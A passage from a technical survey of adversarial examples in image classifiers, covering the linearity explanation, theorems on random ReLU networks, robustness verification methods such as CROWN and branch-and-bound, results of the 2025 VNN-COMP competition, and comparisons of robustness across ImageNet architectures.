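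Their second paper, *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019), extends this to regions in n dimensions. For networks with more units than inputs, the bound on the average number of regions per unit of volume is (TN)ⁿ/n!, where T depends on the sizes of the gradients and the distribution of the biases. In two-dimensional slices through the MNIST input space, the networks had about N²/2 regions, or 1,800 for three layers of 20 units. Each of these layers can cut a flat region into at most 211 pieces, so three layers could produce up to 211³ regions in a slice, or about 9.4 million. However, a 60-unit network has fewer units than MNIST's 784 inputs, so the bound for the full input space is no better than 2ᴺ. The theorem also excludes tied weights, so it does not cover convolutions.

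Even with so few regions, the nearest boundary is very close. In Hanin and Rolnick's experiments, its average L₂ distance from a sample point was between 0.4/N and 1.5/N, where N is the number of units, or 0.002 to 0.008 for three layers of 64 units. Carlini and Wagner's adversarial examples on MNIST were a mean distance of 1.76 from the original images. The two studies used different networks, but the gap is so large that an adversarial example will usually lie many regions away from the original image.

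### Nearly affine across many regions

Crossing a boundary may change the slope only slightly. If 1,000 units contribute equally to a logit's slope along a path and 20 of them switch off, the path has crossed 20 boundaries but the slope has fallen by only 2%. The linearity argument relies on this approximate linearity, which researchers have tested in several ways.

Goodfellow and colleagues plotted the ten logits of a maxout network against ε for one MNIST image. The curves were visibly piecewise linear, and the wrong classifications persisted over a wide range of ε. Carlini and Wagner tested the first 1,000 test images of both MNIST and CIFAR-10 and found a correlation above 0.9 between the target logit and the position on the line from the original image to the adversarial example.

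A correlation of 0.9 still allows considerable curvature. The function t², for example, has a correlation of 0.97 with t between 0 and 1, although its slope rises from 0 to 2. An attacker who relied on the gradient at t = 0 would find a slope of zero. The measurement also covers only lines that end at successful adversarial examples, so it doesn't describe the network in other directions.

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, developed a method that finds every region boundary on a line. They applied it to lines between images and adversarial examples made with the fast gradient sign method, and found that these lines crossed many boundaries. In one set of tests on normally trained networks, the median line crossed 1.36 times as many as a random line of the same length. The average relative difference between the gradient at the original image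 and the gradients farther along the line was more than 250%. They concluded that the central assumption of the linear explanation is false.

The two measurements can both be correct, because only the gradient's component along the line affects how fast the logit changes there. Suppose the gradient at the image has length 1 and points along the line, and farther on it keeps that component but gains a perpendicular one of length 2.5. The relative difference is then 250%, yet the logit rises at the same rate. Sotoudeh and Thakur's result rules out a single affine map that holds in every direction around the image, but it does not show that a step along the initial gradient will fail.

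*On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (2019) tests whether a linear approximation can predict how far an image must move before a network misclassifies it. It estimates this distance from the gradients at the original image and compares the estimate with the distances at which attacks succeed. The two correlate closely, even for ImageNet networks, so the initial gradient helps predict the distance despite the boundaries between linear regions along the way.

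Sotoudeh and Thakur also found that networks trained to resist attacks had up to five times fewer region boundaries than ordinary networks along the same lines in input space. The resistant networks were therefore more linear, which conflicts with the idea that networks are vulnerable because they are "too linear". Linearity is harmful only when the slope is steep enough for a perturbation within the budget to overcome the margin, so a nearly flat affine function is very robust.

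### Shared data

Linearity can explain why each network is vulnerable, but transfer also requires different networks to be vulnerable in similar directions. Goodfellow and colleagues suggest that networks trained on the same task come to resemble the same linear classifier. To test this, they made adversarial examples on a deep maxout network and gave them to a softmax classifier without hidden layers and to an RBF network. When both the maxout network and the softmax classifier were wrong, they chose the same class 84.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for the maxout and RBF networks.

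The higher figure fits the hypothesis, but networks can agree on the wrong class without being linear. Some digits resemble each other, so almost any classifier is more likely to mistake a 4 for a 9 than for a 0. That may be why even the RBF network agreed with the maxout network in more than half of these cases.

Ilyas and colleagues proposed in 2019 that the explanation lies in the data. They argue that images contain patterns that predict the label but that an imperceptible change can reverse. Ordinary training rewards the use of any predictive pattern, so networks of different designs learn to rely on the same fragile ones. In their best-known experiment, they labelled adversarial examples with the attacker's target class and trained a new network on them. The network classified unaltered test images far better than chance, so the perturbations must have contained patterns that help classify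 real images.

Montanari and Wu (2023) point out in *Adversarial examples in random neural networks with general activations* that this explanation is compatible with linearity. A network could combine fragile features in a nearly linear way. But features learned from data cannot be the whole cause, because untrained networks with random weights are also vulnerable.

### Random weights and input dimension

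Consider a ReLU network without biases and with a single output f(x), whose sign determines the class. Doubling the input doubles the output, and the affine map around x has no constant term, so

f(x) = ∇f(x)·x

If the network is nearly linear along its gradient, the sign of f changes at a distance of about |f(x)|/‖∇f(x)‖ from the image x. Dividing this distance by the length of x gives the absolute cosine of the angle between the gradient and the image. Two random directions in n dimensions are almost perpendicular, with a typical cosine of 1/√n. A random network's answer would therefore flip after a change of about 3.6% of the image's length for 784 inputs, and about 0.26% for 150,528 inputs.

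Suppose each weight has mean zero and variance 2/k, where k is the number of inputs to its unit, a common choice for the start of training. In the backward pass from one logit, each weight matrix doubles the gradient's expected squared length, and each ReLU layer halves it because about half the units are off. There is one more weight matrix than there are ReLU layers, so the squared length of the input gradient averages 2, regardless of the number and width of the layers.

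In a wide network with n inputs, the gradient's L1 norm is then about 1.13√n, which is 32 for 784 inputs and 438 for 150,528. With ε = 0.01, the attacker can move the logit by about 0.32 in the smaller case and 4.4 in the larger. If the root-mean-square pixel value is 0.5, the logit itself is typically about 0.7 in both cases. In a 2019 paper, Simon-Gabriel and co-authors proved this square-root growth for many standard architectures, including convolutional ones.

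These calculations use only the gradient at the image, so they do not prove that a step of the necessary size succeeds. In 2020, Daniely and Schacham proved that such a step does succeed for random ReLU networks in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. Bubeck and colleagues proved the same in 2021 for networks with one hidden layer. Later that year, *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, by Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, extended the result to any fixed number of layers.

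Their theorem covers fully connected ReLU networks without biases, with independent, normally distributed weights. For any fixed nonzero input x and any δ between 0 and 1, a single step along the gradient changes the sign of the output with probability at least 1 − δ. The length of the step is at most

c‖x‖√(log(1/δ)/n)

where c depends only on the number of layers. The proof shows that the gradient hardly changes within a fairly large ball around x, although many ReLUs switch on or off there. The narrowest layers matter most, because they limit how many directions the later layers can respond to.

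The theorem also requires the narrowest layer to be at least as wide as a power of the logarithm of the widest layer's width. In the proof, the exponent is 240 times the number of hidden layers. With one hidden layer and a largest width of 1,000, the narrowest layer would need more than 10²⁰⁰ units, even if the unspecified constant were 1. The theorem therefore describes what happens as networks grow without limit and guarantees nothing about a network of realistic size.

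Some limit on depth is also necessary. Bartlett and colleagues prove that a random network can compute a nearly constant function when its depth grows as a suitable power of the input dimension. Such a function has no adversarial examples, but it is useless as a classifier. One reason for this behavior is that random ReLU layers make different inputs more alike. In a wide network, the first layer turns two perpendicular inputs into vectors about 71 degrees apart, and the second reduces the angle to about 60 degrees.

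### Any width and many activation functions

The earlier theorems also set an upper limit on the width, which was about exp(n^0.24) units for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. Montanari and Wu call such limits puzzling because they might suggest that extremely wide networks are more robust. Their own theorem allows the width to grow at any rate.

For one hidden layer, they study

f(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x) + … + aₘσ(wₘ·x)

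where m is now the number of hidden units and all the weights are random. As m and the input dimension grow, one gradient step changes the sign with probability approaching 1, while the size of the step relative to the image approaches 0. The activation function σ must not be constant, and it must be continuous and have a derivative almost everywhere that is continuous almost everywhere and grows no faster than a polynomial. ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and GELU all qualify. They prove a similar result for fully connected networks with more layers.

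The proof is difficult because the gradient depends on the same random weights as the function. But the unit slopes at x depend on the first-layer weights only through the products wᵢ·x, so Montanari and Wu split each weight vector into a part along x and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part is random and independent of the slopes, so the gradient points in an almost random direction. They then show that the function is nearly linear along that direction. The proof does not require near-linearity throughout a ball around x, a stronger property that Sotoudeh and Thakur's measurements call into question for trained networks.

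The theorem fixes the scale of the input. If σ(t) = ReLU(t − 1) and the input is very small, all the preactivations are probably below 1, in which case every unit is off and a small change to the input has no effect.

Another argument, which Montanari and Wu also summarise, applies to any classifier. Suppose inputs follow a standard normal distribution in n dimensions and the classifier assigns half of them to each class. Then at least half of all inputs lie within 0.67 of an input assigned to the other class, while a typical input has length about √n. If photographs were distributed this way, small adversarial perturbations would be unavoidable for every architecture, but they are not. The argument also doesn't explain why these perturbations are so easy to find with a gradient.

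### From random to trained networks

These theorems show that a random network's output is unstable. They do not show that a network misclassifies images it had learned to recognise, because a random network has learned nothing. The proofs also assume independent weights, whereas training makes the weights depend on one another and on the data. Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether trained networks remain nearly linear.

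No theorem can extend the result to all possible weights, because the same architecture can be much more robust after different training. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network on adversarial examples, and its error rate under the fast gradient sign method fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. They point out that a network with a hidden layer, unlike a linear classifier, can represent a function that stays constant near each training image and still separates the classes.

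Montanari and Wu cite a theorem showing that trained networks with one hidden layer are not robust if they classify all their training examples correctly and the number of examples is far smaller than √n, where n is the input dimension. The full CIFAR-10 training set does not meet the second condition, because it contains 50,000 images and √n is about 55.

Experiments suggest that some of the pattern remains after training. Simon-Gabriel and co-authors found that vulnerability still increased with input dimension in trained networks, though less so with stronger regularisation. Training can also change the angle between the gradient and the image. In the calculation for random networks, that angle determined the distance to a misclassification. *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* finds that the ImageNet networks whose gradients aligned better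 with the image were also more robust.

Convolutional layers reuse their weights, so the proofs for independent weights do not apply to them directly. The identity f(x) = ∇f(x)·x still holds for convolutional and residual ReLU networks without biases, since doubling their input doubles their output. It generally fails for transformers, because doubling the input to an attention layer also changes the weights it uses to average.

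## Proving robustness from the layer structure

To show that a trained network is robust at a particular image, we need a proof that covers every image within the perturbation budget. We cannot tell whether it is robust there from the theorems about random weights, or from a failed attack, which may have missed an adversarial example. One adversarial example within the budget is enough to show that it is not robust.

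Verifiers are programs that search for robustness proofs by calculating with sets of values instead of single values. For each operation in the network, they need a sound rule, meaning one that turns a set containing all possible inputs into a set containing all possible outputs. The output set may also contain values that cannot occur. An attacker can use a rough guess in place of a missing derivative, because running the network on the final image shows whether the guess was good enough. A verifier has no such check, so an unsound rule for even one operation invalidates the proof.

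### Multiplying the layer bounds

The simplest rule describes each layer with one number, its Lipschitz constant. If a layer has constant L, a change of length ‖δ‖ in its input changes its output by at most L‖δ‖. For two layers in a row,

‖φ₂(φ₁(x + δ)) − φ₂(φ₁(x))‖ ≤ L₂‖φ₁(x + δ) − φ₁(x)‖ ≤ L₂L₁‖δ‖

and repeating the step gives the product of all the constants for the whole chain. In the L₂ norm, the constant of an affine map is the largest factor by which its matrix stretches any vector, known as the operator norm. The bias cancels. ReLU never increases a difference, so it contributes a factor of 1.

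If L is a Lipschitz constant for the network from input to logits, a perturbation δ changes the difference between any two logits by at most √2·L‖δ‖. An image whose top logit exceeds the next highest by a margin m therefore keeps its class under every perturbation with norm less than m/(√2·L).

In the worked network with two pixels, W₁ has norm √2 and W₂ has norm 2, so L = 2√2 and the margin changes by at most 4 per unit of distance. The image (0.6, 0.3) has a margin of 0.1, which certifies an L₂ radius of 0.025, while the true radius is about 0.035. The constant 4 is tight over the whole input space, because the gradient of the margin is (0, −4) wherever both hidden units are on. Near this image, only the first unit is on and the gradient has length √8, or about 2.83. The certified radius is smaller than the true one because the product bound has to allow for the steepest slope anywhere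 in the input space.

Szegedy and colleagues calculated the layer bounds for AlexNet. A convolution's full matrix is too large to handle directly, so they used the Fourier transform of the kernels to split it into small matrices, one for each spatial frequency. The five convolutional layers have bounds of 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11, and the three fully connected layers have bounds of 3.12, 4 and 4. Their product is about 793,000. With pixel values between 0 and 1, even a margin of 10 would certify a radius of only 0.000009, while a single intensity step in one pixel value is a change of 0.004.

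This product leaves out AlexNet's normalisation and pooling. Szegedy and colleagues give max pooling a factor of 1, which is correct for blocks that do not overlap. But AlexNet's blocks overlap, and one value can be the maximum of four of them, so the safe factor for each pooling layer is 2.

They point out that a large bound does not prove that adversarial examples exist, but a small enough one rules them out. They therefore suggest penalising the layer bounds during training.

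### Why the product loosens with depth

The product of two norms is exact only if the first layer maps the direction it stretches most to the direction the second layer stretches most. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer halves the first and doubles the second. Each has a norm of 2, so the product is 4, but together they leave every vector unchanged. After ten such pairs, the product bound is 1,048,576 and the true constant is still 1.

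Random weights produce a similar gap. In the wide random ReLU networks discussed earlier, the average squared length of a logit's gradient does not depend on depth. But a large square weight matrix in such a network has a norm of about 2.83, so adding ten layers multiplies the product bound by about 33,000. The bound may be less loose than this comparison suggests, because the gradient can be longer at unusual inputs than it is on average.

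### Shortcuts, branches and attention

As in the earlier residual example, the Lipschitz constant of a block y = x + G(x) is at most 1 + L_G, where L_G is the constant of G. The 34-layer ResNet has 16 blocks. If every G had a constant of 1, each block's bound would be 2, and multiplying the bounds would give 2¹⁶ = 65,536 for the blocks together. The bound 1 + L_G also ignores cancellation between x and G(x). If G(x) = −x/2, the block halves its input, so its constant is 0.5, but the bound is 1.5.

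When a module concatenates several branches, the squared length of the total change is the sum of the squared lengths from the branches. The constant is therefore at most

√(L₁² + … + L_k²)

The toy Inception module has branches with constants of at most √5, √2 and 1, so its own constant is at most √8.

For self-attention, no finite constant covers all inputs. In the earlier example with two positions and all three trained matrices equal to 1, the first output for z = (t, s) is

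t + (s − t)·sigmoid(t(s − t))

At t = 0, its derivative with respect to t is ½ + s²/4. This is 1.5 for s = 2 and 25.5 for s = 10, and it keeps growing with s. Pixel values are bounded, so the vectors inside an image transformer are bounded too. A constant therefore exists for the range they can reach, but a verifier has to find that range first.

Layer normalisation has a finite but large Lipschitz constant. Near a vector whose coordinates are all equal, the divisor comes almost entirely from the small constant added to prevent division by zero. If that constant is 10⁻⁵, the operation can stretch a change by a factor of about 316.

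### Interval bounds

The remaining methods use the range of values that each unit can take for images within the budget. We illustrate them on the worked network at x = (0.9, 0.2), with an L∞ budget of 0.12. To keep the numbers simple, we do not clip pixels at 1, so x₁ lies between 0.78 and 1.02, and x₂ between 0.08 and 0.32. The margin of class 1 is 2h₁ − 2h₂ − 0.5, where h₁ and h₂ are the values of the hidden units. At x, both units are on and the margin is 0.7.

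Interval bounds carry a lowest and a highest value through each operation:

- The first preactivation, x₁ − x₂, lies between 0.78 − 0.32 = 0.46 and 1.02 − 0.08 = 0.94. It is always positive, so h₁ has the same range.
- The second, x₁ + x₂ − 1, lies between −0.14 and 0.34, so h₂ lies between 0 and 0.34.
- The margin is at least 2(0.46) − 2(0.34) − 0.5 = −0.26.

A negative lower bound does not prove that the network is robust or that an adversarial example exists. The calculation combines the smallest h₁ with the largest h₂, but no image has both values, because h₁ is smallest when x₁ is 0.78 and h₂ is largest when x₁ is 1.02. Computing a separate interval for each unit loses the information that both units depend on the same pixel.

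### Linear relaxation

CROWN, which Huan Zhang and colleagues published in 2018, keeps this dependence by bounding each unit with linear functions. The first unit is on throughout the budget, so h₁ = x₁ − x₂ exactly. The second can be on or off. Write a₂ for its preactivation, which runs from −0.14 to 0.34. The graph of ReLU over this range lies below the straight line that joins its two ends, so

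h₂ ≤ (0.34/0.48)(a₂ + 0.14) ≈ 0.708a₂ + 0.099

Since h₂ enters the margin with a minus sign, an upper bound on h₂ gives a lower bound on the margin:

margin ≥ 2(x₁ − x₂) − 2(0.708(x₁ + x₂ − 1) + 0.099) − 0.5 ≈ 0.583x₁ − 3.417x₂ + 0.718

The right-hand side is smallest when x₁ is smallest and x₂ is largest. At that point, (0.78, 0.32), it equals 0.08. This is positive, so the network assigns the same class to every image within the budget.

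The true minimum of the margin is 0.22, at the same corner. The relaxation's bound is 0.14 lower because a₂ is 0.10 there and h₂ is therefore 0.10, while the line allows h₂ to be 0.17. Repeating the calculation for other budgets shows that intervals can prove robustness up to a budget of 0.0875 and linear relaxation up to 0.133, while the network is robust up to 0.175.

If a unit has a positive coefficient, the verifier needs a lower bound on it instead. For an uncertain ReLU, Li and colleagues give the rule that any line αa with α between 0 and 1 lies below the graph. The choice of α can matter a lot. To bound the margin in the example above, we need a lower bound on h₂. With α = 0 the bound on the margin is 1.38, and with α = 1 it is 1.18, the true maximum. The α in α,β-CROWN, the tool that developed from CROWN, refers to these slopes. Every choice gives a valid bound, so the tool can adjust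 all the slopes by gradient ascent to tighten the bound without invalidating the proof.

### Branch-and-bound

When the linear bound is too loose, a verifier can split the problem into cases. In the example, the natural split is on the second hidden unit:

- If the unit is on, h₂ = x₁ + x₂ − 1 and the margin is 1.5 − 4x₂, which is at least 1.5 − 4(0.32) = 0.22.
- If the unit is off, h₂ = 0 and the margin is 2(x₁ − x₂) − 0.5, which is at least 2(0.46) − 0.5 = 0.42.

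The smaller of the two bounds is 0.22, the true minimum. With this split, the proof works for every budget below 0.175.

The second bound could be tighter, because it uses the corner (0.78, 0.32), where the unit is on. When the unit is off, a₂ ≤ 0, so adding βa₂ to the margin for any β ≥ 0 cannot raise it. The minimum of this sum over all the images is therefore still a lower bound on the margin in the off case. With β = 2, the sum becomes 4x₁ − 2.5. Its minimum is 0.62, which equals the smallest margin among the images for which the unit is off. These multipliers are the β in α,β-CROWN.

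A verifier can also split the input range. The tutorial by Li and colleagues describes a heuristic that multiplies the absolute value of each pixel's coefficient in the linear bound by the width of that pixel's range, then halves the range with the largest product. In the example, both ranges have width 0.24 and the coefficients are 0.583 and −3.417, so the heuristic splits the second pixel's range. Applying linear relaxation to each half raises the overall bound from 0.08 to 0.193, whereas splitting the first pixel's range would have raised it only to 0.127. Splitting the brighter half of the second pixel's range again raises the bound to 0.22.

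Branch-and-bound repeatedly splits the problem, drops every part whose bound is positive, and continues with the rest. Splitting the input works well when it has few coordinates, but for images with thousands of pixels, verifiers usually split on hidden units instead.

In the procedure Li and colleagues describe, the verifier first runs a PGD attack to look for a counterexample, then tries a single pass of linear bounds. Only if both fail does it split the problem into smaller parts, where it keeps looking for counterexamples. If time runs out, the answer is "unknown".

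### Exact encodings and NP-completeness

For ReLU networks, one can also describe the function exactly and pass the description to a general solver. Mixed-integer programming gives each uncertain unit a variable p that must be 0 or 1. For the second unit of the example, the constraints are

h₂ ≥ 0, h₂ ≥ a₂, h₂ ≤ 0.34p, h₂ ≤ a₂ + 0.14(1 − p)

With p = 0 the constraints force h₂ to be 0, and with p = 1 they force it to equal a₂. If p may take any value between 0 and 1, the last two together reduce to h₂ ≤ 0.708a₂ + 0.099, the line from the linear relaxation. The solver then minimises the margin subject to all the constraints.

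In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues presented Reluplex, which extends the simplex method for linear programming. It temporarily lets solutions violate the ReLU conditions, repairs them one at a time, and splits a unit into its on and off cases only if repairs keep failing. They tested it on ACAS Xu, a set of small networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions.

The same paper proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network. The proof turns logical formulas into networks, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Each formula is made of clauses such as "a or not b or c". The unit ReLU(b − a − c) is 1 if this clause is false and 0 otherwise, so adding up one such unit per clause counts the false clauses. A second sum rules out fractional inputs by adding ReLU(a) − ReLU(2a − 1) for each variable a, which is 0 when a is 0 or 1 and positive in between.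 Some input makes both sums zero exactly when the formula can be true, and deciding whether a formula can be true is a standard NP-complete problem.

Some instances can be solved even though the problem is hard in the worst case. Kaulen and colleagues describe the 2025 verification competition, in which one set of problems consisted of 100 random formulas encoded in this way, with up to 100 variables. Three of the seven tools solved all 100 problems.

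### Bounds on any computation graph

auto_LiRPA, the library underlying α,β-CROWN, applies linear relaxation to general computation graphs. It starts at the output with a coefficient of 1 and works backwards. At each node, it replaces the node's value with a linear bound in terms of the node's parents, choosing the lower or upper bound according to the sign of the coefficient. If a value feeds several operations, its coefficients add up, just as gradients do in backpropagation. At the input, the result is one linear function that lies below the network's output for every image in the budget.

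Shortcuts therefore cause no special difficulty. For the block x − x/2, the shortcut contributes a coefficient of 1 and the branch contributes −½, which add up to the correct ½. Interval bounds treat the two routes separately, so for x between −1 and 1 they give a range of −1.5 to 1.5 instead of the true range of −0.5 to 0.5.

According to Li and colleagues, one such pass takes about as long as computing a gradient. But the relaxation of each nonlinear node depends on the range of its inputs, and the simple method that bounds this range most tightly is to run the same procedure with the node as the output. The total time then grows with the square of the number of layers.

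The library needs one rule for each operation, as automatic differentiation does, but each rule also needs a proof that it holds over the whole range. Supported operations include convolution, max pooling, GELU, softmax and the multiplication of two computed values.

Attention is hard to bound because it multiplies variables together. If x and y both lie between −1 and 1, the planes −x − y − 1 and x + y − 1 bound their product from below. At x = y = 0, both planes give −1, though the product is 0. The dot product of a query and a key adds up many such products, so with 64 coordinates the bound at the origin can be as low as −64. Splitting helps because halving both ranges cuts the error at the centre to a quarter.

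### Work from 2026 on attention and activation functions

An earlier transformer verifier by Shi and colleagues always uses the same one of the two planes. Liu and colleagues, who set out to improve on it, point out that neither plane is best in every case. The larger of the two at each point is a better bound, but it has a fold, and carrying folds through many layers would take exponential time. They write it with a ReLU instead:

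max(−x − y − 1, x + y − 1) = −x − y − 1 + ReLU(2x + 2y)

Replacing the ReLU with its usual lower line, which has an adjustable slope α, gives a plane again. Setting α = 0 gives the first plane, α = 1 the second, and α = ½ the constant −1. Any α between 0 and 1 is sound, so methods that optimise slopes for ordinary ReLU networks also work on attention.

Liu and colleagues tested two versions, one that picks one of the planes by a rule and one that optimises α, on ten text classifiers with 140 robustness problems each. They report tighter results than the earlier method on most problems, but longer running times. The classifiers judge whether a text is positive or negative, and some are versions of TinyBERT, a reduced form of BERT, so the tests do not cover models as large as current language models.

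New activation functions have also required much work by hand. Kern, Antal and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions*, replace this with a general procedure. They choose a slope m and then shift the line mx upwards just far enough to clear the graph:

b = largest value of f(x) − mx over the input range

For the sigmoid between −2 and 2 with m = 0.2, the sigmoid minus 0.2x can reach its largest and smallest values only at the ends of the range or at x = ±0.962, where the sigmoid's slope is 0.2. The largest of the four values is 0.531, at x = 0.962, so 0.2x + 0.531 is a sound upper line. The smallest is 0.469, at x = −0.962, which gives the lower line 0.2x + 0.469. Because shifting the line this way makes it sound for any m, an optimiser can try many slopes without a new proof each time.

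Some functions, such as Mish, have no formula for the points where they have a given slope. For these, the method encloses the function once between two sets of straight segments and uses the segments to decide how far to shift the line. Kern and colleagues needed 154 lines of code to handle functions that take 1,340 lines in α-CROWN, and verified up to 7.8 times as many properties as existing methods.

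### The 2025 verification competition

VNN-COMP runs the verifiers on rented computers of equal cost and sets a time limit for each problem. A benchmark is a group of related problems. In 2025, the regular track had 16 benchmarks and the extended track had 9.

A tool earned 10 points for each correct proof or valid counterexample, earned none for an unanswered problem, and lost 150 for a wrong answer. The organisers then rescaled the points on each benchmark so that the best tool received 100, and added up the scores across benchmarks. The table gives the totals for the regular track under the two rules for counterexamples, one strict and one with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶.

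| Tool | Main method | Score, strict | Score, with tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | linear bounds, branch-and-bound | 1,566.9 | 1,600.0 |
| NeuralSAT | logical solver combined with bounds on the network | 1,430.2 | 1,360.1 |
| PyRAT | zonotopes, branch-and-bound | 1,228.4 | 1,218.5 |
| CORA | zonotopes, splitting of inputs and units | 987.2 | 954.6 |
| NNV | star sets, layer by layer | 796.4 | 697.3 |
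| nnenum | star sets and zonotopes | 740.3 | 740.8 |
| SobolBox | sampling | 593.3 | 529.0 |

(A zonotope is the image of a cube under an affine map. A star set is the image of a region defined by linear inequalities. Unlike separate intervals, both can record that two values rise together.)

With the tolerance, α,β-CROWN came first or tied for first on every regular benchmark. Kaulen and colleagues observe that the best tools are converging on its approach, which uses linear bounds and branch-and-bound on GPUs.

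For the image classifiers, the next table shows how many properties the three leading tools proved and how many they refuted with a counterexample, under the strict rule:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Properties | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | PyRAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNets, CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 100 proved, 29 refuted | 87 proved, 25 refuted, 4 wrong | 61 proved, 25 refuted |
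| ResNet, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 200 | 137 proved, 38 refuted | 116 proved, 37 refuted, 1 wrong | 68 proved, 35 refuted |
| VGG16, ImageNet | 138 million | 18 | 17 proved, 1 refuted | did not enter | 13 proved, 1 refuted |
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 125 proved | 67 proved | 83 proved |

VGG16, a plain chain of convolutional, pooling and fully connected layers, is by far the largest network, yet α,β-CROWN solved every problem on it. This is largely because of the properties being checked. Some allow only one pixel to change and others allow all 150,528 values to change, and when few pixels can change, most units never switch on or off. The difficulty of a proof depends on how many units are uncertain, which cannot be inferred from the number of parameters.

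The vision transformers have fewer parameters than the small MNIST network of Carlini and Wagner, but α,β-CROWN still left 75 of the 200 problems unsolved at an L∞ budget of 1/255. The proposers had also made the networks easier to verify by giving each layer only three attention heads and replacing layer normalisation with batch normalisation, which can be merged into adjacent affine maps after training. The networks classify only about 60% of unaltered test images correctly. But the proposers had removed the problems that a simple linear method could prove, so the success rate on ordinary test images would be higher. The same applies to the ResNets.

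The α,β-CROWN team proposed both ResNet benchmarks and the transformer benchmark. Their choice of problems may favour their tool, although they removed those that its basic method could solve.

### Mistaken proofs

Under the strict rule, NNV won the CIFAR-100 ResNet benchmark, reporting 190 of the 200 properties as proved. But α,β-CROWN received credit for 29 counterexamples on the same benchmark, so at most 171 of the properties can be true. With the tolerance, the judges marked 19 of NNV's answers as wrong, and its score fell from 100 to 0. The errors might come from NNV's statistical method for large networks, which gives only probabilistic guarantees, but Kaulen and colleagues do not say whether that method produced these answers.

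Another benchmark, SoundnessBench, tests verifiers directly with 50 properties, all of them false. Its designers hid the counterexamples to make them hard for PGD to find. CORA claimed to prove 18 of these properties and NeuralSAT 12. The strict rule counted those claims as correct, while the rule with tolerance counted them as errors. A verifier program can be unsound because of a bug or rounding even when the mathematics behind it is sound. Kaulen and colleagues' long-term goal is for tools to output proofs that another program can check.

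### One function, two proofs

Rewriting a network without changing its function leaves its adversarial examples unchanged, but it can still make a verifier fail. The Relusplitter benchmark makes verification problems harder in this way, by rewriting units that are always on or always off so that they become uncertain.

The worked example shows the effect. The first hidden unit is always on within the budget of 0.12, and a₁, its preactivation, lies between 0.46 and 0.94. We can replace h₁ with

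0.7 + ReLU(a₁ − 0.7) − ReLU(0.7 − a₁)

which equals a₁ for every value of a₁. The logits stay the same throughout the budget, but both new units can now be on or off, so the verifier has to relax them. For the second of these, the upper line is 0.5(0.94 − a₁), and for the first, the best choice of lower line is 0. The bound on the margin becomes

1.178 − 0.417x₁ − 2.417x₂

with a minimum of −0.02, at (1.02, 0.32). The original form gave 0.08 and a complete proof. For the rewritten form, a single pass of linear relaxation proves nothing, and the verifier has to split.

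On the Relusplitter benchmark, which mixes rewritten networks with originals, α,β-CROWN solved 171 of 220 problems and PyRAT solved 77. Whether a verifier finds a proof can depend on how the network is written, though its algorithm may run unchanged on both the original and the rewritten form. Carlini and Wagner's claim that architecture does not affect their attacks therefore has no equivalent for verifiers, even on its modest reading.

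## What architecture changes in robustness and transfer

Carlini and Wagner's footnote can also be read as making two stronger claims: that an attack succeeds on every architecture, and that one adversarial example fools many architectures. To test them, we need to know how much architecture affects the distance to the nearest adversarial example, and how often an example made on one architecture fools another. In both cases, it is hard to separate the effect of architecture from those of training data, network size and training method.

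### Eighteen ImageNet networks

In *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018) compared 18 ImageNet classifiers from seven families. The oldest was AlexNet, from 2012, and the most accurate was NASNet, whose building blocks were found by automated search. Iterated gradient-sign steps and Carlini and Wagner's L₂ attack both made the classifiers predict a randomly chosen target class almost every time, so the paper compares robustness by how far the attacks moved the images.

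More accurate networks generally failed after smaller changes. Su and colleagues fitted a line to six networks that offered the best trade-offs between accuracy and robustness:

L∞ distance = 0.062 + 0.029 · ln(error rate)

The line gives 0.038 (about 10 intensity steps out of 255) for AlexNet, which misclassifies 43.1% of unaltered images, and 0.011 (about 3 steps) for NASNet, which misclassifies 17.3%. But the line cannot hold for every network, because it reaches zero at 88% accuracy. The corresponding line for L₂ reaches zero at about 85%, and Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk (2021), in *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples*, attacked a transformer with 85.4% accuracy.

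Su and colleagues conclude that architecture affects robustness more than size does. They cite AlexNet, the most robust of the 18 models, and a small MobileNet that was among the weakest, although their accuracies are similar (56.9% and 59.1%). But AlexNet has 60 million parameters and the MobileNet has 1.4 million, so the difference in robustness could come from size or architecture. Comparisons within families are better evidence. The three ResNets have between 25.7 and 60.6 million parameters and are similarly robust. Fooling the deeper ones takes slightly larger L∞ changes, although they are more accurate, so higher accuracy does not always come with less robustness.

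Image size complicates the comparison too. The study divides each L₂ distance by the number of pixels instead of its square root, which makes networks with larger images look weaker. At 299 by 299 pixels, a network would seem 25% less robust than an equally sensitive one at 224 by 224. (The study's table also lists the three MobileNets as having 128, 160 and 224 layers. Those numbers are the widths of their input images.)

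Success rates can also be misleading, because networks differ in the scale of their logits and the same lead is harder to reach on some than on others. When the attack required the target logit to lead the others by 40, it almost never succeeded on the small MobileNet, even though that network is one of the easiest to fool when measured by the distance between the original and adversarial inputs.

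### Training and robustness

Mahmood and colleagues compared vision transformers (ViT) with ordinary ResNets and with Big Transfer models (BiT), which are convolutional networks pre-trained on a larger image collection. On CIFAR-10, with an L∞ budget of 0.031, accuracy after a single gradient-sign step was 85.2% for the larger BiT model, 56.3% for the largest transformer and 23.0% for a 56-layer ResNet. The Carlini and Wagner attack and the version of PGD used in AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 0% on all of them. The ranking under the single step therefore reflects the weakness of that attack. The designs may still differ in robustness, since a smaller budget might have separated them under the stronger attacks.

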